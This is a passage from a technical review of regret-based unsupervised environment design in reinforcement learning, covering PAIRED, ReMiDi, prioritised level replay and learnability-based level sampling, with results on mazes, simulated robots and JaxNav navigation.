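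Ranking policies by their value in the level that $\Lambda_{\text{return}}$ picks for each of them gives exactly the maximin ranking. Minimax regret needs an extra step, because a policy's value in its highest-regret level differs from its regret there. Dennis and colleagues mix that level with a baseline distribution, in proportions that make the ranking by average value match the minimax regret ranking. They also prove that in a finite problem, some function that assigns levels to policies in this way reproduces almost any sensible ranking of deterministic policies. The main condition is that the ranking never prefers a policy whose best outcome is worse than the other policy's worst outcome.

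### Why the worst maze has no solution

Their mazes are square grids with 169 free cells. A level designer, which is itself a neural network, places the student, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks. The student sees only a five-by-five patch in front of it. If it reaches the goal at step $M$, out of a maximum of $T$, its reward is

$$1 - 0.9\,\frac{M}{T}$$

and otherwise it gets nothing.

A return-minimising adversary can't push the return below zero, and the surest way to reach zero is to wall off the goal. In such a maze, a student that searches every corner earns the same return as one that never moves. Reinforcement learning makes the more rewarding actions more likely, so the student can't learn from identical returns. The exact maximin objective doesn't help either, because a single unsolvable maze in $\Theta$ gives all policies the same worst-case return, as an unavoidable crash did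 in the driving example.

An unsolvable maze has zero regret because the student and the best possible policy both score zero. Regret is never negative, so this is the worst maze a regret-maximising adversary could choose. Any solvable maze where the student fails has higher regret.

Among mazes that the student fails, the adversary gains most from the easy ones. With a limit of 250 steps, the best policy earns 0.964 for reaching a goal ten steps away and 0.64 for reaching one 100 steps away, so a student that fails in both mazes has more regret in the shorter one. In principle, the adversary therefore starts with simple mazes and moves on to longer ones as the student masters them, which creates a curriculum without anyone planning it. This argument depends on the speed bonus. If every success earned the same reward, the adversary would gain nothing by choosing the easier of two mazes that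 the student always fails.

### The PAIRED algorithm

Calculating true regret requires the best policy for every maze the level designer produces, which nobody has. Dennis and colleagues substituted a second student. Their algorithm, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), trains three networks. The *protagonist* is the policy that the developers want, the *antagonist* is a rival student, and the level designer builds mazes that the antagonist should solve and the protagonist should not. Each round of training has four steps:

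1. The level designer generates a maze $\theta$.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the level designer and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.

If $G^A_i$ and $G^P_j$ are the returns from individual attempts, the estimate is

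$$\widehat{R}_\theta = \max_i G^A_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} G^P_j$$

Dennis and colleagues used the antagonist's maximum return because it made the level designer's reward less noisy. This is also reasonable in a maze without chance events, where some policy could repeat the antagonist's best run every time, so the estimate never exceeds the true regret on average. With chance events, such as slipping on the floor, one lucky run could have a higher return than any policy can average, and the estimate could be too high.

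The more serious error is underestimating regret. If a maze is solvable but neither student can solve it, the estimate is zero, the same as for a maze with no solution.

In some runs, the students trained on the ordinary maze reward and only the level designer trained on regret. This worked better for learning to solve long mazes, perhaps because a student's regret also depends on how well its rival does. The policies in the transfer tests below, however, trained on regret.

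### When minimax regret guarantees success

Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret leads to success under fairly strict conditions. Every attainable return must count either as a success, between $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$, or as a failure, between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$. The worst success must be better than the best failure, and the gap between them must be larger than the spread within either band:

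$$C = S_{\min} - F_{\max} > 0, \qquad S_{\max} - S_{\min} < C, \qquad F_{\max} - F_{\min} < C$$

Finally, the theorem requires that a single policy succeed in every level where success is possible. Every minimax-regret policy then also succeeds in all of those levels.

A policy that succeeds in every solvable level always has regret below $C$. In a solvable level, its score and the best possible score are both in the success band, and in an unsolvable level both are in the failure band. The minimax-regret policy's worst regret must therefore also be below $C$. But a policy that fails in a solvable level gets at most $F_{\max}$ when at least $S_{\min}$ was available, which is a regret of at least $C$, so the minimax-regret policy can't fail in a solvable level.

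The paper's appendix shows how the other rules can miss such a policy. In both examples, returns from 75 to 100 are successes and returns from −1 to 0 are failures. Maximin goes wrong in the first:

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Worst value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Success is possible only in level 1, and only B achieves it. Maximin selects A because A scores one point higher in a level where every policy fails.

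The second example has five levels. A safe policy scores 75 in all of them, while each of five risky policies scores 100 in four levels and 0 in the fifth, a different one for each policy. Under a uniform distribution the risky policies average 80, so maximising expected value picks one of them even though it fails completely in one level. Reweighting the levels can't make the safe policy win, because under any distribution at least one risky policy averages 80 or more. Minimax regret picks the safe policy, because its worst regret is 25 and each risky policy's is 100.

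This second example also shows a limit of the theorem when policies may randomise, which matters for PAIRED. Drawing one of the five risky policies at random gives an average of 80 in every level, for a regret of 20, which is lower than the safe policy's 25. Minimax regret then selects a mixture that fails in one run out of five. Its expected return of 80 is still within the success band, so the theorem holds if success means a high enough average, but not if it means succeeding every time. A weaker bound holds for individual runs. In levels without chance events, a randomised policy with a worst regret of $r$ fails in any solvable level with probability at most $r/C$.

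The maze reward doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions either. Successes earn anything from 0.1 to almost 1 and failures earn 0, so successful rewards vary by nearly 0.9, but the gap between a failure and the lowest success is only 0.1. Suppose, for example, there are only two policies and two mazes. A thorough policy earns 0.2 in both mazes, and a hasty one earns 0.95 in the first and 0 in the second. The thorough policy's worst regret is 0.75 and the hasty policy's is 0.2, so minimax regret picks the hasty policy, even though it fails in a solvable maze.

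A smaller speed bonus would fix this. If the reward were $1 - bM/T$, the spread would be at most $b$ and the gap at least $1-b$, so any $b$ below one half would be small enough, provided the return isn't discounted. The adversary would still prefer easy mazes to hard ones.

The premise that one policy can succeed on every level is harder to satisfy, because some levels look alike to the student but require different actions. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) examines this case.

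### What the equilibrium result assumes

The success theorem concerns exact minimax-regret policies. A second theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee that PAIRED's protagonist is such a policy. The first is that training reaches a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The second is that the antagonist and level designer could not raise the protagonist's regret by changing both their strategies together. The proof treats the antagonist and level designer as one player in a two-player game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and applies von Neumann's minimax theorem.

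The condition on joint changes is strong. Suppose some mazes have a locked door and neither student has learned to use a key. The level designer gains nothing by generating such a maze, because the antagonist would fail in it. The antagonist gains nothing by learning to use keys, because no maze needs one. Neither gains by changing alone, although together they could expose a large regret. Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

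Neither result shows that training reaches an equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, and Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) consider it unlikely to do so in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*. The original analysis uses a table of payoffs for finitely many deterministic policies, which players can mix freely, so the minimax theorem applies. But PAIRED trains neural networks, and its objective lacks the convex-concave structure that the theorem needs, as does the objective in robust adversarial reinforcement learning.

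Monette and colleagues replaced the level designer with a list of $N$ levels and a probability $y_\theta$ for each. Their objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_y \; \sum_\theta y_\theta R_\theta(\pi) + \alpha H(y)$$

where $H(y)$ is the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when they are equal. The entropy term keeps the adversary from putting all its weight on one level and makes its side of the problem well behaved. In exchange, the objective is now a smoothed version of the largest regret, which can exceed the true maximum by up to $\alpha \log N$. If the adversary learns much faster than the student, and under some conditions on the network, training provably finds a point where neither side can gain much from a small gradient step.

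The proof shows that the method converges, but the point it converges to need not be a minimax-regret policy, since a very different set of weights might have lower worst-case regret. The practical version of the method also drops some of the proof's assumptions because they hurt performance. This version outperformed earlier methods in two of three environments.

### Results in mazes and on a hopping robot

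Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomisation and with a return-minimising adversary, which used the same level designer without an antagonist. During training, PAIRED gradually lengthened the routes to the goal in its mazes, and its students learned to solve longer mazes than students trained with the other methods. A version of the return-minimising method with several adversaries and students did no better than domain randomisation.

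The researchers then tested the trained policies, with no further training, in mazes that people had designed. They trained each method five times and gave each policy ten attempts per maze. All the methods did well in the easiest tests. In the two hardest, the success rates were:

| Test maze | Domain randomisation | Return-minimising adversary | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0% | 10% | 40% |
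| Maze | 0% | 0% | 18% |

PAIRED has a clear lead here, but it is a long way from solving every solvable maze.

In the locomotion experiment, the level was a sequence of forces on the joints of a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The researchers first limited the adversary to a tenth of the robot's strength, then raised the limit to full strength over 300 rounds of training. From then on, the return-minimising adversary could make hopping impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible. Policies trained with PAIRED also performed better when the researchers changed the robot's mass and the friction of the floor.

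The hopper result directly supports the argument about unsolvable levels. The maze comparison with domain randomisation is less convincing, for a reason that came out a year later.

### What later work found about the level designer

PAIRED's level designer could place 50 blocks in each maze, but the random generator (domain randomisation) in the 2020 comparison had only 25. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gave both methods 50 blocks and found that PAIRED did worse than random generation. At that density, random mazes were complex enough to teach a robust policy. Much of PAIRED's original advantage may therefore have come from the extra blocks.

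When each method had 25 blocks, PAIRED still did worse than random generation, with an average success rate of about 0.2 across eight test mazes, compared with 0.4. Students trained with the return-minimising adversary solved almost nothing. Keeping the random mazes with the highest estimated regret and training only on those raised the average to 0.6. So regret was useful for choosing training mazes, even though training a network to generate high-regret mazes worked less well than generating them at random.

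The level designer is hard to train because it places up to 52 objects before receiving a single reward, which gives little indication of which placements mattered, and because both students change while it learns. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* that the designer's output often narrowed to a few similar designs, and that in one maze experiment the mazes grew emptier as training went on.

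Training failed in a different way on a car-racing task. Early on, the level designer found tracks on which the antagonist did well and the protagonist badly. The tracks became simpler, but after five million steps the protagonist still could not drive round tracks that the antagonist found easy. In a sense the objective was working as intended, since these were easy levels with high regret, but the theory doesn't ensure that the protagonist will learn from them.

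Mediratta and colleagues tried to fix PAIRED in two ways, by adding a bonus for randomness in all three networks and by training the protagonist to imitate the antagonist. On twelve test mazes, the original averaged a success rate of 0.24. The randomness bonus raised it to 0.45, and both changes together raised it to 0.59, close to the 0.64 achieved by training on selected random mazes. Imitation without the bonus lowered it to 0.18. In car racing, a version in which each student imitated the other beat the selection method. These changes add terms to the original objective, so the equilibrium theorem doesn't directly cover the versions that worked best.

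They also do not solve the problem of the weak antagonist. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) tested PAIRED on mazes where a locked door can block the way to the goal. It did about as well as random generation on ordinary mazes, but extremely poorly where the protagonist had to fetch a key. Mead and colleagues attribute this to the antagonist learning from the same mazes as the protagonist, which makes it unlikely to have the skill the protagonist lacks. The level designer then gets no reward for mazes that require that skill. The joint condition in the equilibrium theorem rules out this stalemate.

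Their results also suggest that much of the trouble comes from building the whole maze in advance. When a level designer did this, using a different regret estimate in place of the antagonist, the student's average success rate on ordinary mazes was 0.34, compared with 0.76 for random generation. Mead and colleagues' method generates each part of the maze only when it comes into the student's view, so that rewards arrive soon after the placements that caused them. With the same regret estimate, it reached 0.96. On the key mazes, the rates were 0.08 for building in advance, 0.52 for random generation and 0.93 for Mead and colleagues' method. Their method took about four times as long to train as methods that select from random mazes. It also requires knowing which parts of a level the student can see at each moment, which is simple in a grid but much harder in a 3D game or for a real robot.

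## Mazes where some regret cannot be removed

PAIRED's success theorem doesn't cover levels that look the same to the policy but require different actions. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues show that a few such levels can make a minimax-regret policy useless on almost all other levels.

### Regret that no policy can avoid

Their main example is a T-shaped maze. A corridor ends in a fork, and the goal is in one of the two arms, but the policy can't see which. Reaching the goal pays 1 and taking the wrong arm pays −1. This gives two levels, one for each position of the goal, and the best policy for each level earns 1. A policy that turns left with probability $q$ has regret

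$$R_{\text{left}} = 1-(2q-1) = 2(1-q), \qquad R_{\text{right}} = 1-(1-2q) = 2q$$

The two regrets always add up to 2, so the larger one is at least 1, and a policy that chooses by a fair coin toss achieves exactly 1. No single policy can remove this *irreducible regret*, even with longer training or a bigger network, because the policy cannot observe which level it is in.

The same idea applies to averages. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) splits a policy's average regret under a distribution $\Lambda$ over levels into two parts:

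$$\mathbb{E}_\Lambda[R_\theta(\pi)] = \Big(\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_\Lambda[V_\theta(\pi')] - \mathbb{E}_\Lambda[V_\theta(\pi)]\Big) + \min_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_\Lambda[R_\theta(\pi')]$$

Training can reduce the bracket, which is the policy's shortfall from the best single policy for $\Lambda$. The last term is the irreducible regret of $\Lambda$. If the two T-mazes are equally likely, every policy that picks an arm averages 0, so the bracket is zero and the whole regret of 1 is irreducible. A regret-maximising adversary gains equally from both terms, although the policy can learn only from the bracket.

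Missing information does not always cause irreducible regret. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that when there are finitely many actions, irreducible regret is zero exactly when the same action is best in almost every situation consistent with what the policy has observed. For example, if a robot should turn left whatever is behind a wall, not seeing behind it causes no irreducible regret.

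Even when the best actions conflict, the regret may be small. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, the student sees only nearby cells, but its regret is measured against a policy that goes straight to the goal. If a wrong turn adds 20 steps out of a maximum of 250, it lowers the reward by 0.072, so choosing between the two turns with equal probability has an expected regret of only 0.036.

### How training stagnates

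Suppose that the adversary can also generate ordinary mazes, where the reward is 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and that one policy can solve all of them.

| Policy | Worst regret, T-mazes | Worst regret, ordinary mazes | Worst regret overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin at the fork, solves ordinary mazes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin at the fork, never moves in ordinary mazes | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
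| Always turns left at the fork, solves ordinary mazes | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The policy that never moves in an ordinary maze is exactly minimax-regret optimal. Its worst-case regret is the same as that of the policy that solves every ordinary maze, and lower than that of the policy that always turns left.

Training can get stuck on this policy. The policy tosses a coin in T-mazes, so its regret is 1 in each of them. Its regret in an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, so the adversary generates only T-mazes, half of each kind. The policy already does as well as possible in those, and it no longer trains on any mazes where it could improve. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*. Which of the tied policies training produces typically depends on chance and the network's initial weights.

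The guarantee is that regret in any level will not exceed $r^*$, the smallest achievable worst-case regret. It limits behaviour only in levels where a policy's regret could exceed $r^*$. In the example, $r^*$ is 1, and no policy can have that much regret in an ordinary maze, so the guarantee does not limit behaviour there. The T-mazes would set this bound for every other level even if they were extremely rare in use.

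This problem disappears when $r^*$ is zero, because a policy that meets the bound is then optimal in every environment. *SPADE* (2026) trains reasoning agents in environments generated by a regret-maximising designer. It proves that the agent is optimal in every environment at any equilibrium where neither the agent nor the designer randomises. But the proof assumes that a single policy can be optimal in every environment, which excludes cases like the T-maze.

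Maximin produces the same tie between policies that solve ordinary mazes and policies that don't, because the best guaranteed value in the T-mazes is 0 and a policy gets at least 0 in an ordinary maze even if it never moves. Expected value would break the tie, since solving ordinary mazes raises the average under any distribution that includes them.

### Bayesian level-perfect policies

Beukman and colleagues break the tie by solving a series of minimax-regret problems. Let $\pi$ be the policy from the first problem and $\Theta'$ the set of levels that its adversary uses. A *history* is everything a policy has observed and done so far in a run, and $H_\pi(\Theta')$ is the set of histories that can occur when $\pi$ acts in levels from $\Theta'$. The next policy must act exactly as $\pi$ does after any of these histories, but can do anything after others. The adversary must choose from the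 remaining levels:

$$\min_{\pi' \,=\, \pi \text{ on } H_\pi(\Theta')} \;\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta\setminus\Theta'} R_\theta(\pi')$$

The levels this second adversary uses then join $\Theta'$, and the process repeats until $\Theta'$ contains every level. The result is a *Bayesian level-perfect* policy. In the example, the first round makes the coin toss at the fork permanent. Ordinary mazes look different from the mazes with the fork, so the second round can reduce regret on them from 0.9 to zero.

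Each round leaves regret unchanged in the levels that earlier adversaries used, because the policy behaves identically in them. It also never increases the largest regret over the remaining levels, because keeping the old policy is always an option. The final policy is therefore still minimax-regret optimal over the full set.

The "Bayesian" in the name comes from another theorem. After every history that the final policy can reach, it acts optimally for some probability distribution over the levels it might be in, and Bayes' rule updates that distribution as observations arrive. This rules out standing still in a solvable maze, which isn't the best action under any distribution over solvable mazes.

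Minimising worst-case regret afresh after every observation can ruin the overall guarantee. In Beukman and colleagues' counterexample, a policy must bet $100 on whether it is in level A or level B after seeing a signal that is right 99% of the time. Betting on the signal earns $98 on average in either level, for a regret of $2. But both levels are still possible after the signal, so minimising worst-case regret from that point means choosing a level by coin toss, which has a regret of $100 over the whole game. The refinement avoids this by changing the policy's behaviour only in situations that no earlier adversary could have led it to.

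This restriction can also preserve bad choices. Suppose two doors both lead to the T-maze's fork, and the first policy always happens to use the right-hand one. In another level that looks the same at first, only the left-hand door leads to a reward of 0.5. The first policy has a regret of 0.5 there, which is below the bound of 1, and later rounds can't change its choice of door because the same history occurs in the T-mazes. Using the left-hand door would have removed this regret without increasing regret in the T-mazes. A stricter rule would compare tied policies by their second-largest regret across all levels, then their third-largest. Beukman and colleagues leave that to future work.

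### The ReMiDi algorithm

Their algorithm, Refining Minimax Regret Distributions (ReMiDi), follows the definition closely:

1. Train a policy and a regret-maximising adversary until they reach equilibrium, then store both.
2. Start a new policy and a new adversary, which proposes levels.
3. In each proposed level, use the stored policies after any history that could have occurred in an earlier round, and the new policy after any other history.
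4. Update the new policy and adversary only on runs that could not have occurred in an earlier round.
5. Store the new pair at equilibrium and return to step 2, until the adversaries have used every level.

If every round reaches equilibrium, the combined policy is Bayesian level-perfect. In practice, Beukman and colleagues trained each adversary for a fixed amount of time and used at most four. Each adversary was a collection of high-regret levels selected from randomly generated ones, as in the method that outperformed PAIRED. To check whether a level was new, the program replayed the policy's actions in the levels already collected and compared the observations.

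They also trained a single network instead of storing separate policies. They updated it only on the parts of a run that differed from earlier levels, but the same weights determine its behaviour everywhere, so these updates could still change what it did in earlier levels. The theorem's guarantee of unchanged regret therefore holds only approximately for the trained policies.

### Results with and without conflicting levels

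The experiments compared ReMiDi with ordinary regret-based training. All but the simplest also included an adversary that selected levels with low returns. For the mazes, the researchers calculated exact regret from the shortest path to the goal, so errors in estimating regret can't explain the failures.

The simplest test had six one-step levels with two actions each. When every level had its own observation, ordinary minimax regret training reached zero regret in all six, so no refinement was needed. The researchers then paired the levels so that both levels in a pair shared an observation. The rewards imply that the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 1 for one pair and 0.175 for each of the other two. Ordinary training soon reached the bound of 1 but stopped sampling the other two pairs before the policy was optimal on them. ReMiDi reached the optimum for all three pairs.

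In the maze test, half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes. Ordinary regret-based training came to use T-mazes almost exclusively, and its policies did poorly on ordinary test mazes, while ReMiDi's did better. In another version, the adversary could blank out everything the student saw. Ordinary regret-based training then used these blanked-out levels almost exclusively, but its policies still solved many of the test mazes. ReMiDi's policies again did better.

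The clearest result comes from a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. When the policy can see the answer, the reward is 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. When the answer is hidden, the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing at random then has a regret of about 19.7, while the largest possible regret with a visible answer is 2. A minimax-regret policy can therefore ignore visible answers. ReMiDi and ordinary training both guessed correctly about one time in 64 when the answer was hidden. When it was visible, ReMiDi was always right, but ordinary training failed because it had hardly ever used levels with visible answers.

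On simulated robots, some levels required walking despite disturbances to the robot's actions. Others paid 10,000 or −10,000 depending on an action whose correct value the policy couldn't observe. The average returns for walking without disturbances, over ten training runs, were:

| Training method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting high-regret levels | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
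| Selecting low-return levels | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

These tests show that stagnation can happen, but not how often it does, because Beukman and colleagues designed the tasks to have high irreducible regret. They acknowledge that irreducible regret has not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks, partly because a single policy can often do well in every level. They also suggest that it matters less when the regret estimates are inaccurate.

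That second kind of protection isn't dependable. If both of PAIRED's students turn left or right with equal probability in a T-maze, the antagonist's best return over ten attempts is almost certainly 1 and the protagonist's average is about 0, so the estimated regret is about 1, like the true regret.

### What the refinement costs

In the worst case, ReMiDi needs as many rounds as there are levels, and must find a separate equilibrium in each round. With a fixed training budget, more rounds leave less time to find each equilibrium.

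The algorithm also has to determine whether an earlier level could have produced a given history. It can check by replaying the history's actions in that level if the simulator is deterministic. Otherwise, chance events can make two runs of the same level differ. Beukman and colleagues suggest recording the random seed as part of the level, or training a model to estimate how likely each history is under the earlier adversaries.

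### Other ways to break ties

A cheaper option is to stop the adversary from abandoning levels. The entropy term used by Monette and colleagues has this effect. Once the adversary has chosen its best probabilities, their objective equals

$$\alpha \log \sum_\theta e^{R_\theta(\pi)/\alpha}$$

which falls whenever regret falls in any level. With two T-mazes, 1,000 ordinary mazes and $\alpha=0.1$, it is 1.59 for the coin-tossing policy that never moves in ordinary mazes and 1.07 for the one that solves them. The tie is gone, although this objective may also accept a slightly higher worst-case regret in exchange for improvements elsewhere. Beukman and colleagues object that more entropy would still leave training inefficient, since the adversary would keep returning to levels with nothing left to teach.

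Another approach replaces regret with *learnability*, defined as $p(1-p)$ for a level that the policy solves with probability $p$. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability to choose training levels, citing evidence that common regret estimates correlate poorly with it. Learnability would help in the lever game, where random guessing gives a score of only 0.015. But a policy that tosses a coin in a T-maze has $p=0.5$, which gives the maximum score of 0.25, even though the policy has nothing left to learn. Always turning left would reduce the score to zero in both T-mazes but raise the worst-case regret to 2.

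Monette and colleagues tested their method with both exact regret and learnability as the score. Exact regret gave the best results on the hardest solvable mazes. On a more varied set of grid tasks, their method beat earlier ones only when it used learnability, but their convergence proof doesn't cover that version.

If designers know how often each hidden condition occurs, they can use those probabilities in training. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, gave the example of a self-driving car that trains mostly on icy roads and then drives too slowly in fair weather. Their method still selects difficult levels, but at each step it redraws the hidden condition from its true probabilities, given what the car has observed, and trains on the outcome that would follow.

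In a T-maze whose goal is on the left 90% of the time, an agent trained this way would always turn left. That earns 0.8 on average but has a regret of 2 when the goal is on the right, so the designers have returned to optimising expected value for the hidden part of the maze. The method also assumes that training never completely drops a level that occurs in use, but a stagnating adversary does drop such levels.

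In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) describe a weaker tie-breaker that doesn't require assigning probabilities to the cases. Among tied maximin policies, it rejects any that another policy *dominates*, meaning the other does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. In their example, one action reaches a rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and another with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ ranges from 0 to 0.5. Both actions earn nothing in the worst case, $\xi=0$, but the second is better in every other case. They prove that an undominated maximin policy always exists, and their algorithm finds one with little more computation than ordinary robust planning. In the maze example, this test would reject the policy that never moves.

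Dominance can't rule out any policy when every policy is best in some environment. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) study a government that must use trial results from other countries to decide whether to adopt a policy. Even unlimited data from those countries may not reveal whether the policy would help at home. They prove that no decision rule dominates any other in a broad class of such problems, and that infinitely many rules minimise worst-case regret when the uncertainty is large enough.

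They propose choosing the rule that randomises least often, because governments may be reluctant to decide by lottery. In a numerical example, they compare this rule with an earlier minimax-regret rule. For each possible true effect in the most similar country, they find each rule's worst regret. The rule that randomises least has the lower worst regret at nearly every value, even though the two rules have the same worst-case regret overall.

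## Robot navigation with estimated regret

Beukman and colleagues could use exact regret because a program can find the shortest path through a small grid maze. Most tasks have no such easy way to compute the best solution, so practical methods estimate regret. PAIRED does this with a second student, but most later methods train only one student and estimate its regret from its own runs.

### Replaying levels with high scores

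*Prioritised level replay* (PLR), which dates from 2021, does without a trained level designer. It alternates at random between two steps. In one, it generates random levels, runs the policy in them, gives each a score that is meant to approximate regret, and stores the highest-scoring levels in a buffer. In the other, it draws levels from the buffer, trains the policy on them and updates their scores. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* gives the probability of drawing level $i$ as

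$$P(i) = (1-\tau)\,\frac{\text{rank}_i^{-1/\beta}}{\sum_j \text{rank}_j^{-1/\beta}} + \tau\,\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j (c-C_j)}$$

where the highest score has rank 1, $c$ counts the draws so far and $C_i$ is the count when level $i$ last came up. With $\beta=1$ and three levels in the buffer, the first fraction is 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. Using ranks stops one extreme score from dominating the draw. The second fraction favours levels that have not come up for a long time, because their scores describe an older version of the policy.

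Robust PLR scores new random levels but trains only on levels from the buffer, whereas the original method trains on both. Robust PLR's policy therefore trains only on levels that the adversary has selected, as the minimax-regret argument requires, although that argument also assumes exact regret and an equilibrium. Robust PLR is the version that beat PAIRED in mazes with 25 blocks.

ACCEL, from 2022, makes small random edits to high-scoring levels, such as adding a wall, and keeps the edited levels that also score highly. Hard levels can then develop over many edits instead of having to appear by chance. All of these methods depend on the score being a good guide to regret.

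### Positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo

Many reinforcement learning methods train a second network alongside the policy. It predicts $V(o_t)$, the return that the policy will collect from observation $o_t$ onwards. The error in one step of this prediction is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)$$

and *positive value loss* (PVL) combines these errors over a run of $T$ steps:

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{k\ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k\Big)$$

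If $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the inner sum is the return collected from step $t$ onwards minus $V(o_t)$. PVL is then the average amount by which the return exceeded the prediction, with shortfalls counted as zero. It uses the return the policy happened to get in place of the best attainable return.

*Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) uses the highest return that the policy has ever obtained in the level, $R_{\max}$:

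$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\big)$$

The table shows how these scores differ from regret on solvable levels that give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, ignoring discounting. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, its regret is $1-p$. The table gives the first step's average contribution to each score, both with accurate predictions and with a network that predicts 0.8 for every level because it cannot distinguish them. It assumes that the policy has already succeeded at least once wherever $p$ is above zero.

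| Success rate | True regret | PVL, accurate | MaxMC, accurate | PVL, always 0.8 | MaxMC, always 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

MaxMC equals regret when predictions are accurate, except in levels the policy has never solved. When predictions are poor, MaxMC gives the same score to every level the policy has solved at least once, and PVL is highest in levels the policy always solves.

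Another limitation of MaxMC, which Mead and colleagues point out, is that it suits only tasks that give their whole reward at the end, because $R_{\max}$ covers the entire run while $V(o_t)$ covers only the rest of it from step $t$.

### Levels the robot could already solve

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested these scores in JaxNav, a simulator they wrote for robot navigation. A robot half a metre wide must cross an 11-by-11-metre map in which walls fill up to 60% of the one-metre cells. It receives laser distance readings with a range of six metres, the direction of the goal and its own speed, and it sets its forward and turning speeds. The robot gains 4 points for reaching the goal and loses 4 for a collision. It also receives small rewards for approaching the goal and small penalties for time taken and for being close to obstacles. The gaps between obstacles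 are about as tight as those in the BARN Challenge, an annual contest for real robots.

They ran the best policy that PLR had produced with MaxMC on random levels, selected 2,500 levels spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1, and ran the policy again to score each one. MaxMC scores had a slight positive correlation with success rate, the opposite of true regret, which falls as success rises in solvable levels. PVL scores were weakly related to how close a level's success rate was to 50%, but they were so noisy that levels the robot had already mastered often scored as highly as those it solved about half the time.

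The paper's abstract goes further and states that the estimates correlate with success rate and not with regret. The 2,500 levels alone are weak evidence for that, since the correlation was slight and came from a single trained policy. The contents of the buffers are better evidence. Averaged over training, the median level in PLR's buffer had a success rate of 96% with PVL and 98% with MaxMC, and the median level in ACCEL's had 95% and 100%. Much of the training therefore took place on levels from which the policy had almost nothing left to learn.

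Rutherford and colleagues suspect poor value predictions are the cause. A robot that sees only nearby walls has little information about whether the route ahead is easy, so its predictions are closer to the table's constant 0.8 than to its accurate predictions.

To check whether the objective was at fault, the researchers trained another policy on levels chosen by $1-p$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on a level, using only levels with a route to the goal. On these levels, the score is close to true regret, and the policy did about as well as the one trained with the best method in the study. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the policy did poorly, because every impossible level gets the maximum score of 1. Regret therefore worked well as a guide to training only when the researchers could measure success directly and knew which levels were solvable.

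### Training on levels the policy sometimes solves

Rutherford and colleagues replaced the regret estimates with learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on a level. Learnability peaks at 0.25 when the policy solves the level half the time, falls to 0.09 at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and is zero at 0% or 100%. The factor $p$ is the chance of a successful run to learn from, and $1-p$ is the room for improvement. Regret would rank a level solved 10% of the time well above one solved 50% of the time.

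Sampling for Learnability (SFL) measures $p$ by brute force. In JaxNav, it draws 5,000 random levels, runs the policy for 2,000 steps in each and keeps the 100 with the highest learnability. It trains on those for 50 updates and then draws a new set. The extra runs add little training time because they happen in parallel and involve no learning. Training a single robot took 46 minutes with SFL, compared with 42 for PLR and 84 for robust PLR. The levels SFL selected had an average learnability of 0.22. Those in PLR's buffers averaged 0.01 or 0.02, close to the 0.01 average of the random levels SFL chose from.

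Earlier work had mostly tested policies in a few hand-designed mazes. Rutherford and colleagues instead drew 10,000 random solvable levels and ran each policy ten times in every level. They then took the $\alpha$ per cent of levels where that policy did worst, ran it again in those levels and reported its average success rate. They used new runs because a policy does badly in some levels only through bad luck, so reusing the first results would make the average too low. Statisticians call this average over the worst cases the *conditional value at risk*.

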